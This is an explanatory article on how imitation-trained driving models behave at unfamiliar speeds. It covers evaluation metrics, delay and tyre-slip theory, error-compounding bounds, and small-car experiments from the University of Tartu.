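# How imitation-trained driving models behave at unfamiliar speeds and in unfamiliar conditions

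## Imitation-trained driving models and the two ways of testing them

An imitation-trained driving model is a neural network that learns to drive by copying recorded driving. A competent driver takes out a car fitted with cameras, and the network learns to reproduce the driver's actions from the camera images. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a network of the late 1980s that turned images of a road into steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), treats PilotNet as the modern reference point. PilotNet, from 2016, learned from human demonstrations to steer a real car on real roads.

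Any set of recordings leaves out some speeds and conditions that the car may later have to drive in. Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste (2024), in *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance...*, mention that in earlier tests on a full-size car they ran steering models at 0.5 to 0.8 times the speed at which the human had driven the same spot. Driving slowly was safer, but the models had never learned to do it. This raises the questions of whether a model fails at a new speed, and whether its developers could have predicted the failure from its error on recorded driving, which is usually the first number they look at.

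### Learning to copy a driver

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning applied to driving. The training data consist of pairs: an observation $o_i$ (one camera frame or several, sometimes with other sensor readings) and a target $y_i$, which is what the expert driver did at that moment. The model, or policy, is a function $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$. Training searches for the weights that make the average mismatch between model and expert as small as possible, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write as

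$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ puts a number on the mismatch for one observation. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trains a model that outputs throttle $\tau$, brake $b$ and steering $\delta$, and uses

$$\mathcal{L} = H(\hat\tau-\tau) + H(\hat b - b) + (\hat\delta-\delta)^2$$

where a hat marks the model's output and $H$, the Huber loss, is half the square of any error up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that. Suppose the expert gave 0.40 throttle, no brake and 0.30 steering, and the model outputs 0.30, 0 and 0.20. The loss for that frame is 0.005 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.015. Training draws frames in random order and adjusts the weights to bring such numbers down. Nothing in the sum depends on where the car would have gone next, or on how long the network takes to compute its answer.

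Many models output a planned path instead of commands. The path is a series of points that the car should reach at set times over the next few seconds. A separate controller, usually conventional control software, works out the steering and throttle. Tampuu and colleagues call this design "end-to-mid". Guan and colleagues describe paths as the dominant output in current research, partly because engineers can check a path against the road edge and other cars before the vehicle follows it.

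Whether a model outputs commands or a path matters a good deal when speed changes. Two metres before a bend, the camera image looks almost the same at 5 m/s and at 10 m/s, but the right steering command differs because a faster car has to begin its turn earlier. A model that outputs commands must account for this difference itself. A path round the bend keeps roughly the same shape at both speeds, with its points farther apart at the higher speed, and the controller deals with inertia and slip. Tampuu and colleagues therefore expect a change of speed to affect path models less. They still expect some effect, because a model that takes in several frames receives unfamiliar input and any path goes slightly out of date while the network computes it.

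A model's output also determines which scores testers can use. If the model plans a path, they can measure in metres how far the path lies from the recorded one. A steering command is harder to judge on its own, since its effect depends on the vehicle's state. Path models can also be hard to judge, because a good controller can hide the faults of a weak planner.

### One bend, two tests

If a human drives around a left-hand bend at 10 m/s while a camera records 20 frames a second, the car travels half a metre between frames.

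In open-loop evaluation, which some papers call off-policy or offline testing, developers keep this recording out of the training data and feed it to the trained model frame by frame. At the start of the bend, the human steered 0.30 to the left and the model outputs 0.27, so the tester records an error of 0.03. The next frame still shows the road from where the human was, because the model's output does not steer the car.

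In closed-loop evaluation (on-policy or online testing), the same model steers the car, on a road or in a simulator. Its steering output of 0.27 turns the car slightly less than the bend requires, so the camera takes the next frame from slightly nearer the outside edge. If the model again steers too weakly, the car runs steadily wider and may reach positions absent from the human recordings. The error is harmless if the model responds to the shifted view by steering harder and bringing the car back. The open-loop test gives an error of 0.03 in both cases.

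Tampuu and colleagues add two differences in timing. Computing delay has no effect in open-loop tests, but on the road the car keeps moving until the command reaches the wheels, and it travels farther in that time at higher speeds. Slow computation also means fewer decisions per second, so the car can follow one command for too long, overshoot, and then weave around the line it should follow.

Researchers still use open-loop tests mostly because they are far quicker than closed-loop ones. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that a closed-loop evaluation in simulation takes hours per model and gives scores that vary from run to run, whereas an open-loop test gives nearly the same result every time.

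### Scores for recorded drives

For models that output commands, the usual open-loop score is the mean absolute error (MAE):

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat a_i - a_i|$$

Here $a_i$ is the expert's command and $\hat a_i$ is the model's. If the expert steers 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30 over four frames and the model outputs 0.12, 0.17, 0.29 and 0.28, the absolute errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, and the MAE is 0.02. Taking absolute values removes the direction of each error. A model that errs by 0.02 to the right in every frame therefore has the same MAE as one whose 0.02 errors alternate between left and right, although the constant rightward error would carry a car out of its lane unless the model corrected it later.

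For planned paths, testers measure displacement error, the straight-line distance between each planned position $\hat p_t$ and the recorded position $p_t$ at the same moment. The average displacement error (ADE) takes the mean over the $T$ points of the plan, and the final displacement error (FDE) takes only the last point:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert_2 \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T \rVert_2$$

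If a two-second plan has a point every half second, and those points lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 m to the side of the recorded positions, its average displacement error (ADE) is 0.4 m and its final displacement error (FDE) is 0.9 m. Papers that report an "L2 error" usually mean an average like the ADE.

Displacement error combines errors in steering and speed because each point belongs to a moment in time. A plan that follows the recorded line exactly along a straight road, but 1 m/s slower, is 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m behind at the four points. Its ADE is 1.25 m, three times that of the plan veering sideways, though the sideways plan may well be more dangerous. The recorded path is also only one driver's choice. If the driver overtook a cyclist, a plan to wait behind the cyclist would score badly even if it was safe.

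### Scores for whole drives

Closed-loop tests need a score for everything that happens along a route. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, that is the Driving Score. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, a set of test routes for CARLA, define it over $n$ routes as

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

$\text{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed, and $p_{ij}$ is the penalty factor for its $j$-th infraction. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the factors: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting anything else, and 0.70 for running a red light. Jia and colleagues give the example of three runs that each cover 90% of the route and run zero, one and two red lights. The runs score 90, 63 and 44.1, which average to a Driving Score of 65.7.

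The Success Rate is stricter:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{n_\text{success}}{n_\text{total}}$$

A route counts as a success only if the car reaches the destination in the allotted time without an infraction. None of the three runs meets these conditions, so their Success Rate is 0%. A fourth run that met them would raise the Driving Score to 74.3 and the Success Rate to 25%.

Scores with the same name are not always comparable, partly because protocols differ in whether they penalize slow driving. CARLA's rules penalize driving much more slowly than nearby traffic, and *SafeDrive* lists the penalty factor as 0.70. Bench2Drive's standard protocol leaves this penalty out of both the Driving Score and, as *SimLingo* (2025) notes, the Success Rate. It instead reports a separate Efficiency figure, which *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026)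 describes as the car's speed relative to surrounding traffic, averaged over 20 checkpoints along the route. Published papers use both protocols, so a model that drives very slowly can lose many points for slowness in one paper and none in another.

The other variation concerns how penalties add up. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replace the product of factors with

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j\, m_{ij}}$$

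where $m_{ij}$ counts infractions of type $j$ on route $i$ and $c_j$ is a weight, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. The maintainers of CARLA's leaderboard made the change because the product rewarded giving up. Consider a model that hits another vehicle in every quarter of a route. Under the product rule its score after each quarter runs 15, 18, 16.2 and 13.0, so it does best by stopping halfway. Under the new rule the sequence is 14.7, 20.8, 24.2 and 26.3, and carrying on pays. Bench2Drive keeps the product, but its routes are too short for the trick to matter much.

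### Three ways to leave the training data

Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the model's training data. In driving, three causes are worth separating.

Night driving is an input shift for a model trained only on daytime recordings. The pixels change, but the correct steering for a given bend and speed stays the same.

Taking the same bend faster is a task shift. A single frame from two metres before the turn may be practically identical to one in the training data, but the correct output is different because the car must now turn earlier. A model that has learned the original output perfectly will still produce it and turn too late.

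A policy-induced shift occurs when the model's own earlier outputs lead to an unfamiliar view. For example, a car may drift half a metre off its lane in daylight and at the usual speed. The expert rarely drove there, so the training data contain few examples of how to get back, and further errors can compound. The view is also unfamiliar at night, but the model's outputs don't cause that change.

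A change of speed can cause an input shift, a task shift and a policy-induced shift at once. At 20 frames a second, the car moves half a metre between frames at 10 m/s and a full metre at 20 m/s, so a model that compares consecutive frames has an input shift as well as a task shift. If its steering is then wrong, the car drifts, which causes the policy-induced shift.

This limits what an open-loop test could reveal. Recordings at the usual speed don't include the new input or the new task. An expert's recordings at the new speed do, so a model's error on them might be a warning sign, but no expert recording includes the drift that the model itself would cause.

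### What the common benchmarks run on

| Benchmark | Source of the scenes | What the model's output does |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Real drives with camera, lidar and radar recordings | Nothing; testers compare it with the recorded path |
| nuPlan | Real drives, with an open-loop and a closed-loop mode | In closed loop it moves the car among boxes that stand for other road users |
| NAVSIM | Real drives with their original sensor data | It sets one four-second plan, while other traffic replays as recorded |
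| CARLA with Bench2Drive | Computer-generated towns | It moves the car, which changes the next camera image, and traffic reacts |
| Bench2Drive-R and similar simulators | Real camera logs, from which a generative model renders new views | It moves the car, and the simulator renders what the camera would then record |

Some of these designs are more useful than others for studying speed. Jia and colleagues point out that about three quarters of nuScenes frames call only for driving straight, which leaves few bends where a steering error could show. nuPlan runs in closed loop but renders no new camera images, so it cannot test a model that relies on cameras. NAVSIM keeps the real images and replaces displacement error with the PDM Score, which rates a plan on collisions, road departure, progress and comfort. But each plan ends after four seconds, and the model never has to continue driving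 from where the plan leads.

Bench2Drive makes the model deal with the consequences of its own actions. Its 220 routes, each about 150 metres long, cover 44 kinds of situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out, under varied weather. It also supplies a common training set of two million frames, which another driving program recorded in the simulator. However, everything in it is synthetic. Simulators built from real camera logs try to avoid this limitation, but Guan and colleagues caution that their developers must validate the rendered images and the behaviour of the simulated traffic separately. Otherwise, a crash could result from a rendering flaw that no real camera would produce.

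## Theory: how speed changes the task and how errors grow

Driving a bend at twice the speed takes half the time, but the bend is the same length. Describing steering per metre of road instead of per second therefore removes most of the effect of speed from the equations. The rest comes from delay and the tyres.

### Steering measured per metre

Let $s$ be the distance that a car has travelled along its lane, $y$ its offset from the lane centre in metres, and $\theta$ the angle between its heading and the lane in radians. The curvature $\kappa$ of the car's path is the change of heading per metre, which equals one over the turning radius. A bend of 100 m radius has a curvature of 0.01 per metre. For small angles,

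$$\frac{dy}{ds} = \theta \qquad \frac{d\theta}{ds} = \kappa$$

Murphy (1994), in *Analysis of Robotic Vehicle Steering and Controller Delay*, built an equivalent model for a camera-steered military truck at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppose now that a policy steers back towards the centre in proportion to both errors:

$$\kappa = -k_1 y - k_2 \theta$$

On a bend the policy adds the curvature of the road, and $y$ and $\theta$ measure the departure from the ideal line. Putting the three equations together gives

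$$\frac{d^2y}{ds^2} + k_2\frac{dy}{ds} + k_1 y = 0$$

When the policy outputs curvature, speed does not appear in this model, so a car that starts half a metre off centre follows the same path back at 5 m/s and at 30 m/s. Setting $k_1 = w^2$ and $k_2 = 2w$ makes the car return without overshooting. With $w = 0.2$ per metre, the half-metre offset shrinks to 20 cm after 10 m and to under 5 cm after 20 m.

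Close to the lane centre, any smooth policy that steers from a single frame behaves roughly as if it used these two constants, even though a neural network does not contain them explicitly. Pure pursuit, a standard path-following rule, behaves exactly this way for small errors. It steers along the arc that meets the path a distance $d$ ahead of the car, and Murphy shows that on a straight path this gives $k_1 = 2/d^2$ and $k_2 = 2/d$. MathWorks says in *Pure Pursuit Controller* that users of its version can change the vehicle's speed at any point, because the rule outputs a curvature.

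### Delay counted in metres

A real policy steers on an old image. If $\tau$ seconds pass between the camera's exposure and the response of the wheels, the car covers $v\tau$ metres in the meantime. This is the spatial delay, and it brings speed back into the model:

$$\kappa(s) = -k_1\, y(s - v\tau) - k_2\, \theta(s - v\tau)$$

To find how much delay the car can tolerate, try an offset that changes as $e^{\lambda s}$. The equation becomes

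$$\lambda^2 + (k_1 + k_2\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda v\tau} = 0$$

Exactly at the limit, the car weaves about the lane centre and the weave neither grows nor dies out, so $\lambda = i\omega$. Equating magnitudes gives $\omega^4 = k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2$, which for $k_1 = w^2$ and $k_2 = 2w$ means $\omega \approx 2.058\,w$. Equating phases gives $\omega v\tau = \arctan(k_2\omega/k_1) \approx 1.332$. The car is therefore stable only if

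$$v\tau < \frac{0.647}{w}$$

For $w = 0.2$ the limit is 3.24 m. A car with a delay of 0.2 s reaches it at about 58 km/h, and a car with a delay of 0.1 s at about 117 km/h. These speeds illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how any particular car will behave, since $w$ varies between policies. In this model, halving $w$ doubles the limit to 6.5 m, so the car can tolerate twice the speed at the same delay, but it then needs twice the distance to correct an offset.

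With the pure-pursuit constants, the same calculation gives a limit of about $0.52\,d$, so a car that steers this way must respond before it has covered much more than half its look-ahead distance. Murphy derives a similar condition in a different way and includes a filter that smooths noise out of the lane measurements but adds lag. Even with no computing delay, the car stays stable only if it travels less than $d$ during the filter's time constant. In one of Murphy's examples, a car travels at 25 m/s and looks 9 m ahead. By his criterion, a time constant of only 0.15 s and a delay of only 0.1 s put it almost exactly at the limit.

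Such simple models have some experimental support. Heredia and Ollero (2007), in *Stability of autonomous vehicle path tracking with pure delays in the control loop*, solved the delayed equation directly for straight paths and constant bends. They then drove two outdoor vehicles close to the predicted limit and found that the predictions held.

The model underestimates errors once the tyres are at the limit of their grip. *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a small neural network, trained without any delay, that steered a simulated car towards waypoints at a constant 75 m/s. The car travelled only 1.5 m during the average computation time of 0.02 s, but it still lost control in the turns. It stayed under control with a method that allowed for the delay.

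Delay also affects the recordings, because human drivers turn the wheel slightly before a bend to allow for the car's lag. *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving* (Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild, 2023) gives the necessary lead distance as delay times speed. If the steering lags by 0.2 s, a driver at 10 m/s gives the command 2 m early, and a model trained on those drives learns to do the same. The correct lead is 1 m at 5 m/s and 3 m at 15 m/s, so the model turns 1 m too early at the lower speed and 1 m too late at the higher one. On a bend of 50 m radius, turning 1 m late leaves the car about 0.4 m outside its intended path after another 20 m if nothing corrects it.

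In general, the model's actions are misplaced by $(v_\text{new} - v_\text{old})\,\tau$ metres. Any computing time that was absent during recording adds to this error. Tampuu and colleagues also note that fast driving with a short delay can resemble slow driving with a long one. For example, a car at 20 m/s with a 0.1 s delay and a car at 10 m/s with a 0.2 s delay must both decide 2 m ahead.

Murphy proposes dead reckoning as a remedy for computing delay. While the computer works out a goal point on the road, inertial sensors can measure how far the vehicle has moved and turned. The controller should then steer for the goal point from where the vehicle is now rather than where it was when the camera took the picture. This works because the goal point is a fixed place on the road. A planned path is a series of such places, so a controller that follows a model's planned path can apply the same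 correction. A steering command alone can't be corrected this way because it doesn't refer to a place.

### Tyre slip

The other effect that brings speed back is that tyres slip sideways when a car corners. In a steady bend of radius $R$, the front wheels need an angle of

$$\delta = \frac{L}{R} + K\frac{v^2}{R}$$

where $L$ is the distance between the axles, $v^2/R$ is the sideways acceleration, and $K$ is the understeer gradient, the extra angle per unit of that acceleration.

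Take $L = 2.8$ m, $R = 100$ m and $K$ equal to 3 degrees per g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Geometry alone requires a steering angle of 1.60°. At 10 m/s the sideways acceleration is 0.10 g, and slip raises the angle to 1.91°. At 20 m/s the acceleration is 0.41 g and the angle is 2.83°, about 48% more than at 10 m/s for the same bend. The increase depends heavily on the vehicle. Murphy measured only 0.8 degrees per g on the NIST truck, which would make the increase about 14.5%.

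Suppose a policy learned to output a steering angle of 1.91° on this bend at 10 m/s and outputs the same angle at 20 m/s. The car then follows an arc of 148 m radius and drifts 0.65 m to the outside within 20 m of road. If the policy instead learned 2.83° at 20 m/s and outputs that angle at 10 m/s, the car follows an arc of 68 m radius and cuts 0.96 m to the inside over the same distance. Running a model slowly as a precaution can therefore produce a larger error than running it too fast, at least per metre of road.

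Both figures assume that the policy never reacts to the drift. If the policy steers back, slip has only a modest effect. With $w = 0.2$, the car at 20 m/s settles about 12 cm outside its line.

When a model outputs curvature, some part of the system still has to increase the wheel angle at higher speeds to produce that curvature. The NIST controller sent its commands as curvatures and assumed that the wheel angle alone determined the curvature. This held on the truck below 3 m/s, but at 20 m/s the truck turned less than commanded.

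### Speed as an input or an output

A network that takes in several frames could in principle estimate the car's speed from how much the image changes between them, but it may never learn to. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of recordings in which the driver always does 50 km/h on straights and 25 km/h in turns. The scene already determines the speed in these recordings, so estimating it separately does not reduce the training loss. A network that hasn't learned to estimate speed can't use it to adjust its steering.

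If the model receives the car's measured speed as an input, it can distinguish a slow approach from a fast one. This removes the task shift within the range of recorded speeds. Outside that range, the speed reading is an unfamiliar input, and the training data doesn't determine how the network responds.

Some models output speed and steering together and can learn which steering suits each speed. But test teams often cap the speed for safety, and the car then drives slowly with steering meant for a higher speed. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that a model that outputs a full probability distribution over speed and steering pairs would avoid this, because the team could pick the most probable pair with a speed below the cap.

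A change of speed should affect path models less, but this advantage shrinks in aggressive driving, where the best line through a bend depends on speed. Motion blur can also make their predictions less accurate as speed rises.

### Equal errors, unequal drift

The per-metre model also quantifies the difference between a constant error and an alternating one, which the MAE does not show. Two policies drive along a straight road, each with a mean absolute curvature error of 0.001 per metre, or 0.16° at the front wheels for a 2.8 m wheelbase.

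The first policy always errs to the left. If nothing corrects it, the offset after 50 m is

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.001 \times 50^2 = 1.25 \text{ m}$$

The second policy's error changes sign every metre. The car's heading error rises to 0.001 rad and falls back to zero every 2 m, averaging 0.0005 rad, so after 50 m the car is 2.5 cm off course. After 100 m it is 5 cm off course, compared with 5 m under the first policy.

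Whether the policy corrects itself matters just as much. If the left-leaning policy also steers back with $w = 0.2$, its drift stops where the correction balances the error, at $0.001/0.04$ m, which is again 2.5 cm. An open-loop test on well-centred driving cannot distinguish this policy from the one that ends up 1.25 m away, because the recorded car stays close to the lane centre, where $k_1 y$ and $k_2\theta$ are almost zero for any $k_1$ and $k_2$. The recordings therefore also contain very little information for learning these constants.

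A change of speed tends to produce the harmful kind of error. In the slip example, the policy steers too little throughout the bend, so its error is always in the same direction. Testers who recorded an expert at 20 m/s would measure an error of 0.92° in the bend and almost none on straights. If a quarter of the frames came from bends like this one, the average error would be 0.23°.

### Bounds that count mistakes

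Theorists have studied how errors build up without reference to cars. They count time steps instead of metres, and they ask how the total cost of a drive depends on its length $T$. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of $T$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows. Each step costs between 0 and 1, $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. If the policy's action differs from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits, then

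$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound has one factor of $T$ because a mistake can happen at any step, and another because, in the worst case, a single mistake takes the policy somewhere unfamiliar and spoils every later step. With 20 decisions a second, a ten-second drive has $T = 200$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, independent mistakes would spoil 0.2 steps on average, while the bound allows up to 40 of the 200.

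Some problems do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction task in which each output becomes the next input, and their formula for it gives about 18 wrong outputs in 200 at the same $\varepsilon$. But the theorem gives only an upper bound and does not show that driving comes close to it.

A better bound holds if mistakes are cheap to undo. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive, supposing that the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

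$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

On a wide, empty road, an expert might recover from a wrong action within five steps, which gives $u = 5$ and a bound of 1 instead of 40. Next to a parked lorry, one wrong action can ruin the whole drive, so $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

The $\varepsilon$ in this second formula, unlike the earlier one, is the rate of disagreement on the states that the policy itself reaches, so it can't be measured from recordings of the expert. Ross and colleagues devised DAgger (dataset aggregation) to make this rate small. The expert drives first, and the developers train a policy on the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert gives the right action for every state it reaches. The developers add these states and actions to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. In early rounds they can let the expert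 make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies meets the linear bound up to a constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best available policy on the data from all rounds, so the guarantee is weak if no available policy can imitate the expert on both recoveries and ordinary driving. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally lack. DAgger covers the speeds at which the policy drove while collecting states. Labels for states collected at 10 m/s teach a model to recover from drift at 10 m/s, with the lead and wheel angle that suit that speed.

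### When the length of the drive stops mattering

For years the contrast between $T^2$ and $T$ was the main theoretical argument for interactive methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain behavioural cloning can do much better than $T^2$ if training minimizes the log loss, which penalizes a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. They measure reward instead of cost and let the total reward of a drive lie between 0 and $R$. With $n$ recorded drives and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the reward lost through imitation is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

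$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the drive does not appear in the formula. If only arrival earns a reward, $R$ is 1 and a long drive is no worse than a short one. If every step earns a reward, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly with $T$.

The proof counts drives in which the policy and the expert disagree at least once, rather than individual frames in which they disagree. Until the first disagreement, the car is in the same situation whichever is in control, so the probability that a drive contains a disagreement is the same whether the expert or the policy drives. The extra factor of $T$ in the older argument came from moving from the expert's states to the policy's.

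The result holds only if the set of candidates includes the expert's own policy, the network uses the same weights at every step (as nearly all networks do), and the expert is deterministic. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, the loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the number of drives needed can again grow as $T^2$ when every step earns a reward. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not increase the share of reward lost.

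The formula describes how the loss scales but doesn't help in planning data collection. A network with a million 32-bit weights has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 22 million. With $R = 1$, the bound would rule out nothing until it dropped below 1, which would take about 180 million drives. Finer measures of a network's complexity would give lower figures.

### Continuous steering and exponential growth

All the bounds so far depend on the policy matching the expert exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue that this is unattainable when the action is a real number. A policy that steers 0.2999 where the expert steered 0.3000 has made a mistake under the theorem's definition, so its $\varepsilon$ is practically 1 and the bound exceeds the highest possible cost. They prove that exact matching fails in this way for a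 simple class of functions on an interval. A learner can reduce its average error to about $1/n$ from $n$ noiseless examples, but its rate of disagreement with the expert stays at 1. Dividing the steering range into bins makes exact agreement possible again but introduces a rounding error, which can compound.

With the usual distance-based error, a learner's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the expert and the system are smooth and any disturbance dies out quickly, both with the expert in control and with no control. With enough drives, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to $\varepsilon_n$. When it acts for itself for $T$ steps, its error is still at least a constant times $1.05^T\varepsilon_n$, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may vary. The factor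 $1.05^T$ is about 131 after 100 steps and over 17,000 after 200. The value 1.05 is specific to this construction and is not an estimate for a vehicle.

In the construction, the state has two directions, and the expert's drives show how to act in only one of them. Two systems fit these drives equally well. A policy that matches the expert still has one free number $a$, which sets its response in the other direction. In one version of the example, each step multiplies an error in that direction by $1.4 + a$ in the first system and by $a - 0.9$ in the second. These factors always differ by 2.3, so at least one has a magnitude of 1.15 or more whatever $a$ is, and the error grows in at least one system. Both systems would settle if left alone, but matching the expert cancels the coupling between the directions that made one of them settle.

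The theorem covers every learning method that uses only recordings and has no information about the system's dynamics, provided that the resulting policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and has no randomness beyond noise with the same distribution in every state. A method that used the dynamics could be restricted to policies that keep the system stable, and their error has a limit that does not depend on $T$.

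Simchowitz and colleagues trained ordinary behavioural cloning on their constructed system and found that its closed-loop cost rose during training while its error on held-out expert data fell. Choosing a checkpoint by open-loop evaluation would therefore have given the wrong one. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random start, did better. Action chunking, in which the policy carries out several actions before it takes in a new observation, did better still. Chunking helped because the system settles by itself while the policy is not reacting. A car does not settle in this way, because if the wheels stay straight, a heading error persists and the offset keeps growing.

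Their positive result seems more useful for driving. If the expert's recorded states are spread densely around the usual path, for instance because of noise added to the expert's actions, the error of behavioural cloning grows at most linearly with $T$, even if the system would not settle without control. For a car, this means recording a driver who is repeatedly pushed off the path and steers back, which supplies the missing information about $k_1$ and $k_2$.

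### Which assumptions a car meets

| Assumption | Where it matters | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can match the expert's action exactly | The $T^2$ and $uT$ bounds, and the bound without $T$ | No, unless the model chooses among fixed steering bins |
| An expert could undo a wrong action cheaply | The $uT$ bound | Often on an open road, seldom close to a kerb or another vehicle |
| The candidate policies include the expert's | The bound without $T$ | Doubtful, since a human driver uses memory, hearing and mirrors |
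| The expert is deterministic | The bound without $T$ in its strong form, and the exponential result | No, the same driver takes the same bend differently on different days |
| Disturbances die out without control | The exponential result | No, a heading error persists |
| The learner does not know the dynamics | The exponential result | True of a network that outputs commands; a path model's controller can use a vehicle model |
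| Recorded states spread around the usual path | The linear bound for continuous actions | Not in ordinary driving, only if someone adds disturbances |

None of these theorems fits a car closely. The exponential result proves that bad cases exist among well-behaved systems. A car is a harder case than the system constructed in that proof because it does not settle without steering. It is also easier in one respect, because its engineers know that turning the wheel left moves it left, and the proof depends on similar knowledge being missing.

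The theorems also assume that the system and the expert are the same at test time as in the recordings, so they describe only the policy-induced shift. A new speed changes how the car responds and what the expert would do, so a policy can be stable at one speed and unstable at another. For example, the policy with $w = 0.2$ and a delay of 0.2 s has a spatial delay of 2.8 m at 50 km/h, and an offset dies out. At 72 km/h the spatial delay is 4 m, and the car swings roughly every 18 m, with each swing about twice as wide as the one before. The network's weights and its error on the original recordings are the same in both cases.

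## Small cars driven at a speed they were not trained on

In theory, a policy trained on fast driving should turn too early at low speed, and one trained on slow driving should turn too late at high speed. Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia tested this on model cars. The journal article by Tampuu and colleagues combines two master's theses, each with its own recordings. In *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift*, Roosild (2022) trained steering models at one speed and ran them at another. In *Effect of Delays/Lag and Fighting it in Self-driving Neural Networks*, Uduste (2022) used one kind of driving and slowed down the computer.

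### Two speeds and a teacher

Both theses used the Donkey Car, an open-source car a tenth the size of a real one. Its crashes do little harm, and the University of Tartu estimates that collecting data and evaluating models takes a fifth to a tenth of the time needed with its full-size car.

The track was a 17 m loop with wooden walls 60 to 80 cm apart, five left turns and one right turn. A small on-board computer received 20 camera frames a second and set the steering, the only thing the network controlled. The car could not measure its own speed, so Roosild timed the laps and raised the throttle as the battery ran down and the electronics heated up.

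Slow laps averaged 24.25 s (0.7 m/s) and fast laps 14.85 s (about 1.1 m/s). Tampuu and colleagues told a reviewer that they had aimed to make the fast speed twice the slow speed. The ratio was 1.6 because the motor lacked the torque to go any slower and the human driver could not steer well at higher speeds.

The gamepad's thumb stick also made it hard for the human driver to give moderate steering commands, especially in a hurry, so the fast recordings would have contained rougher steering than the slow ones. Roosild therefore trained a teacher model on drives at several speeds and had it steer the car for the final recordings, 64 fast laps and 41 slow ones. Each new model then learned from the teacher's driving at only one speed. Some received only the latest camera frame, and others the latest three.

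For the open-loop test, Roosild trained each kind of model five times, holding back a different fifth of the recordings each time, and averaged the errors on the held-back frames. Those frames came from the same track, so the test measured how well a network reproduced the teacher's steering on bends it had already seen dozens of times. For the closed-loop test, Roosild trained one more model of each kind on all the recordings at its speed.

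### Steering error and collisions side by side

The errors below are mean absolute errors on a scale where −1 is full left and 1 is full right.

| Model | Error, trained speed | Error, new speed | Collisions, trained speed | Collisions, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-trained, one frame | 0.0232 | 0.0473 | 0 | 10 |
| Fast-trained, one frame | 0.0237 | 0.0266 | 2 | 16 |
| Slow-trained, three frames | 0.0888 | 0.1298 | 0 | 20 |
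| Fast-trained, three frames | 0.0612 | 0.0614 | 8 | 19 |

Every model hit the walls far more often at the new speed, whether it was higher or lower. Someone checking only open-loop error would have had a warning about the slow-trained models, since the error doubled for one and rose by 46% for the other. They would have had little warning about the fast-trained single-frame model, whose error rose by 12% while its collisions rose from 2 to 16.

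When the fast-trained model with three frames was driven slowly, its error rose by 0.3%, which no developer would notice, but its collisions more than doubled. This case matters most in practice because test teams often run a model slowly as a precaution.

Error is also a poor guide to which model drives better. The slow-trained model with three frames had an error of 0.0888 at its own speed and hit nothing. The fast-trained single-frame model had less than a third of that error on slow recordings but hit the walls 16 times in slow driving.

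Tampuu and colleagues explain the last row of the table by a bias in all their models toward steering less sharply than the teacher, since slower driving needs less sharp steering. Suppose the teacher steers 0.60 on a bend at the higher speed and 0.50 at the lower one, and the fast-trained model outputs 0.55 both times. Its error is 0.05 on both recordings, but it steers too little at the higher speed and too much at the lower one. Comparing signed errors on each bend would test this explanation directly.

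The collisions fit both this account and the theory. Models trained on fast driving turned a slow-moving car too early and too sharply, and it hit the inside wall. Models trained on slow driving turned a fast-moving car too late and too weakly, and it hit the outside wall.

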